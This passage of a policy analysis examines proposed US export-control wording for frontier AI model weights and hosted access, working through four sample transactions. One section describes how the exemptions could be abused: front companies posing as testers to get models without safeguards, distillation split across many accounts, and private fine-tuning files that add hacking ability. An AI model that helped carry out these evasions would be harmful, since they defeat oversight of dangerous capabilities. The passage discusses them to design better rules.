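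The last clause would have changed the June order the most, by giving Anthropic until the following Tuesday to comply and requiring Lutnick to specify the danger.

### Four transactions

| Transaction | Present US law | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| A California laboratory posts a high-risk model's weights with a paper | Probably no license, but no court has ruled on the first upload | No license after 14 days' notice, unless a court blocks the release |
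| An American university lets a partner in Seoul work with a company's unreleased weights | No license for ordinary weights, unless a letter arrives | No license if the weights stay on a logged server |
| A London firm tests a model without its safeguards for help with biological weapons | No license for use of the model; possibly one for some replies | No Commerce license; the arms rules may still require one |
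| A mining company in Chile subscribes to a model hosted in Virginia | No license under BIS's 2014 opinion, but Commerce might send a letter like June's | No license; a letter could interrupt service for 30 days |

**The open release.** The sample wording requires slightly more of the laboratory than today's rules, which let it post ordinary weights without telling anyone. In return, the laboratory no longer has to worry about a letter arriving the night before the launch. The clause also lets it put copies on foreign servers shortly before launch, which today counts as exporting unpublished weights. Under either set of rules, the paper needs no license once it is public, and the researchers can send a draft to foreign co-authors beforehand if their research is fundamental.

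In the joint project, the Korean group would probably prefer its own copy of the weights so that it could retrain the model on its own machines, but the research clause does not cover such a copy. Today the American university could still send one with the company's permission, because the weights are unlisted and the partner is an ordinary university. If BIS listed the weights, the university would need a license to send the copy but not to work on the shared server. Either way, the two groups could exchange their own findings under the existing exclusion, as long as the company had not kept a veto over publication.

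Most of the difficulty with a foreign tester comes from the model's replies. Suppose the model gives the London firm unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, BIS requires no license to send certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Britain is a member, so the firm's British staff may be able to read the reply without a license. A Brazilian microbiologist on the same team would probably need a license or an exception, because Brazil is not a member. The testing clause would cover both the British staff and the microbiologist.

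A Commerce Department exemption would not cover a model's reply that described a biological agent modified for military use, because the State Department controls that information. The State Department's usual exemptions for Britain exclude biological agents, so some of the most important tests would still not be exempt, and the tester might discover this only after asking the model the question.

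In the subscription case, Chile is under no embargo and the model's weights stay in Virginia. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes such cross-border use as access to a capability rather than possession of technology, and the hosted access clause adopts that distinction. The clause does not depend on the user's nationality because, as the R Street Institute points out, an email address does not reveal it, location is easy to fake, and an American can forward the model's reply to anyone.

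A provider may still export controlled technology through a model's replies without knowing it, for example if a mining engineer asks about blasting and receives unpublished details of a controlled detonator. The clause protects a provider that kept the safeguards BIS specified. If BIS never specified any, the clause would not protect providers, so Congress would need to give BIS a deadline.

### How people could abuse the exemptions

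A company might publish weights just to supply a customer that it could not otherwise serve. The easiest way to do this is to post the file at an obscure address for an hour and tell only the customer. The words "any member of the public" should rule this out, because people who cannot find the page cannot download the file, but a final rule should also require a public announcement. If the company releases the weights to everyone, only the notice and the court order could stop it.

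Notice would be hardest on small open-source developers, who may not have a lawyer or know how their model scores on the government's criteria. Limiting notice to high-risk models helps them but leaves a gap, because much of a model's usefulness can come from later training. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes export controls for concentrating on the creation of models when most capabilities spread through adaptation and use. A company could publish an ordinary model and privately send a customer the small file that makes it good at hacking. The clause does not protect that file, because it is unpublished.

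A front institute in a permitted country can fake a research project by writing a credible plan and even publishing an article at the end. Requiring the weights to stay on a controlled system does much more to prevent theft than requiring a plan. It would also hinder honest researchers, especially those who need to alter a model heavily or run it on equipment the host does not have. A poorer university might be unable to provide such a system. Companies could host it instead, but they would then be able to watch researchers who were studying the companies' own mistakes.

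A military intelligence service could set up a testing firm to get a model without safeguards. Ownership records and staff screening would expose a careless front company, but a patient one might pass both checks. Keeping the model on the developer's servers therefore matters more, because the developer can read the logs and end the test, though it can't recall replies already sent. The paperwork would fall mainly on independent testers, who sometimes find problems that large firms miss. They could work through an established institute that keeps the records for them. The audits that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would add security but make testing harder for small groups.

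The hosted access clause has to deal with distillation, in which a customer copies a model by sending it many queries. Such a customer would exceed the volume limit, and the provider would have to identify the customer's owner. The obvious way to avoid this is to split the queries among thousands of accounts. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the government itself said the conduct it complained of in July involved fraudulent API access and smuggled chips. An ownership form will not deter people who already use false names, so the clause counts linked accounts together. Providers would have to look for shared payment details and similar patterns of queries.

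Resellers and large honest customers would bear most of the burden, and some would object to revealing their own clients. A volume limit low enough to catch every small distillation effort would also catch ordinary software companies, so it would be better to set the limit high and leave smaller cases to contracts and account bans.

### The case for discretion

Officials who want discretion can point to problems with past rules. BIS was slow to write its rule on hacking tools, and its 2025 threshold for model weights, 10^26 training operations, was soon out of date. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. A list of dangerous capabilities could become outdated just as easily, because a model may turn out to be good at something that nobody thought to test. Officials may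 also have intelligence about a buyer or an attack that they cannot put in a public rule.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. At the July hearing, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. He was answering a Republican who had asked about scrutinizing the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

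Kessler did not defend letters as a permanent system, however. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that he described the June controls as a step toward objective, government-wide standards. It is reasonable to use a letter this way, because it gives officials who have just learned of a danger time to write a public rule. The 30-day limit in the sample wording would make that follow-up mandatory, and an 0Y521 entry would give BIS a quick way to do it.

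The duty to cover comparable models would take away some of the government's discretion. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Under the sample wording, Commerce would have had to restrict those models too or let the order against Anthropic lapse. Officials might object that one company's safeguards were worse than another's, but they could write the rule to control models that fail a specified safeguard test, which every developer could try to pass.

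Thirty days may be too short for a danger that the government can't describe in public, so Congress could allow a second period with a judge's consent. The judge could review secret evidence in a closed hearing, but the company might have to respond without seeing it. This would take longer than sending a letter, but would probably still be quick enough for a hosted model, since the provider can restrict it during the hearing.

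Discretion is easier to defend for open releases, because the government cannot correct a mistake afterward. Fourteen days is very little time to test a new model, find a serious danger and persuade a judge. A more cautious Congress might choose 30 days, the limit in the executive order. A large company could plan around the extra 16 days, but a small laboratory might lose its chance to publish before a competitor.
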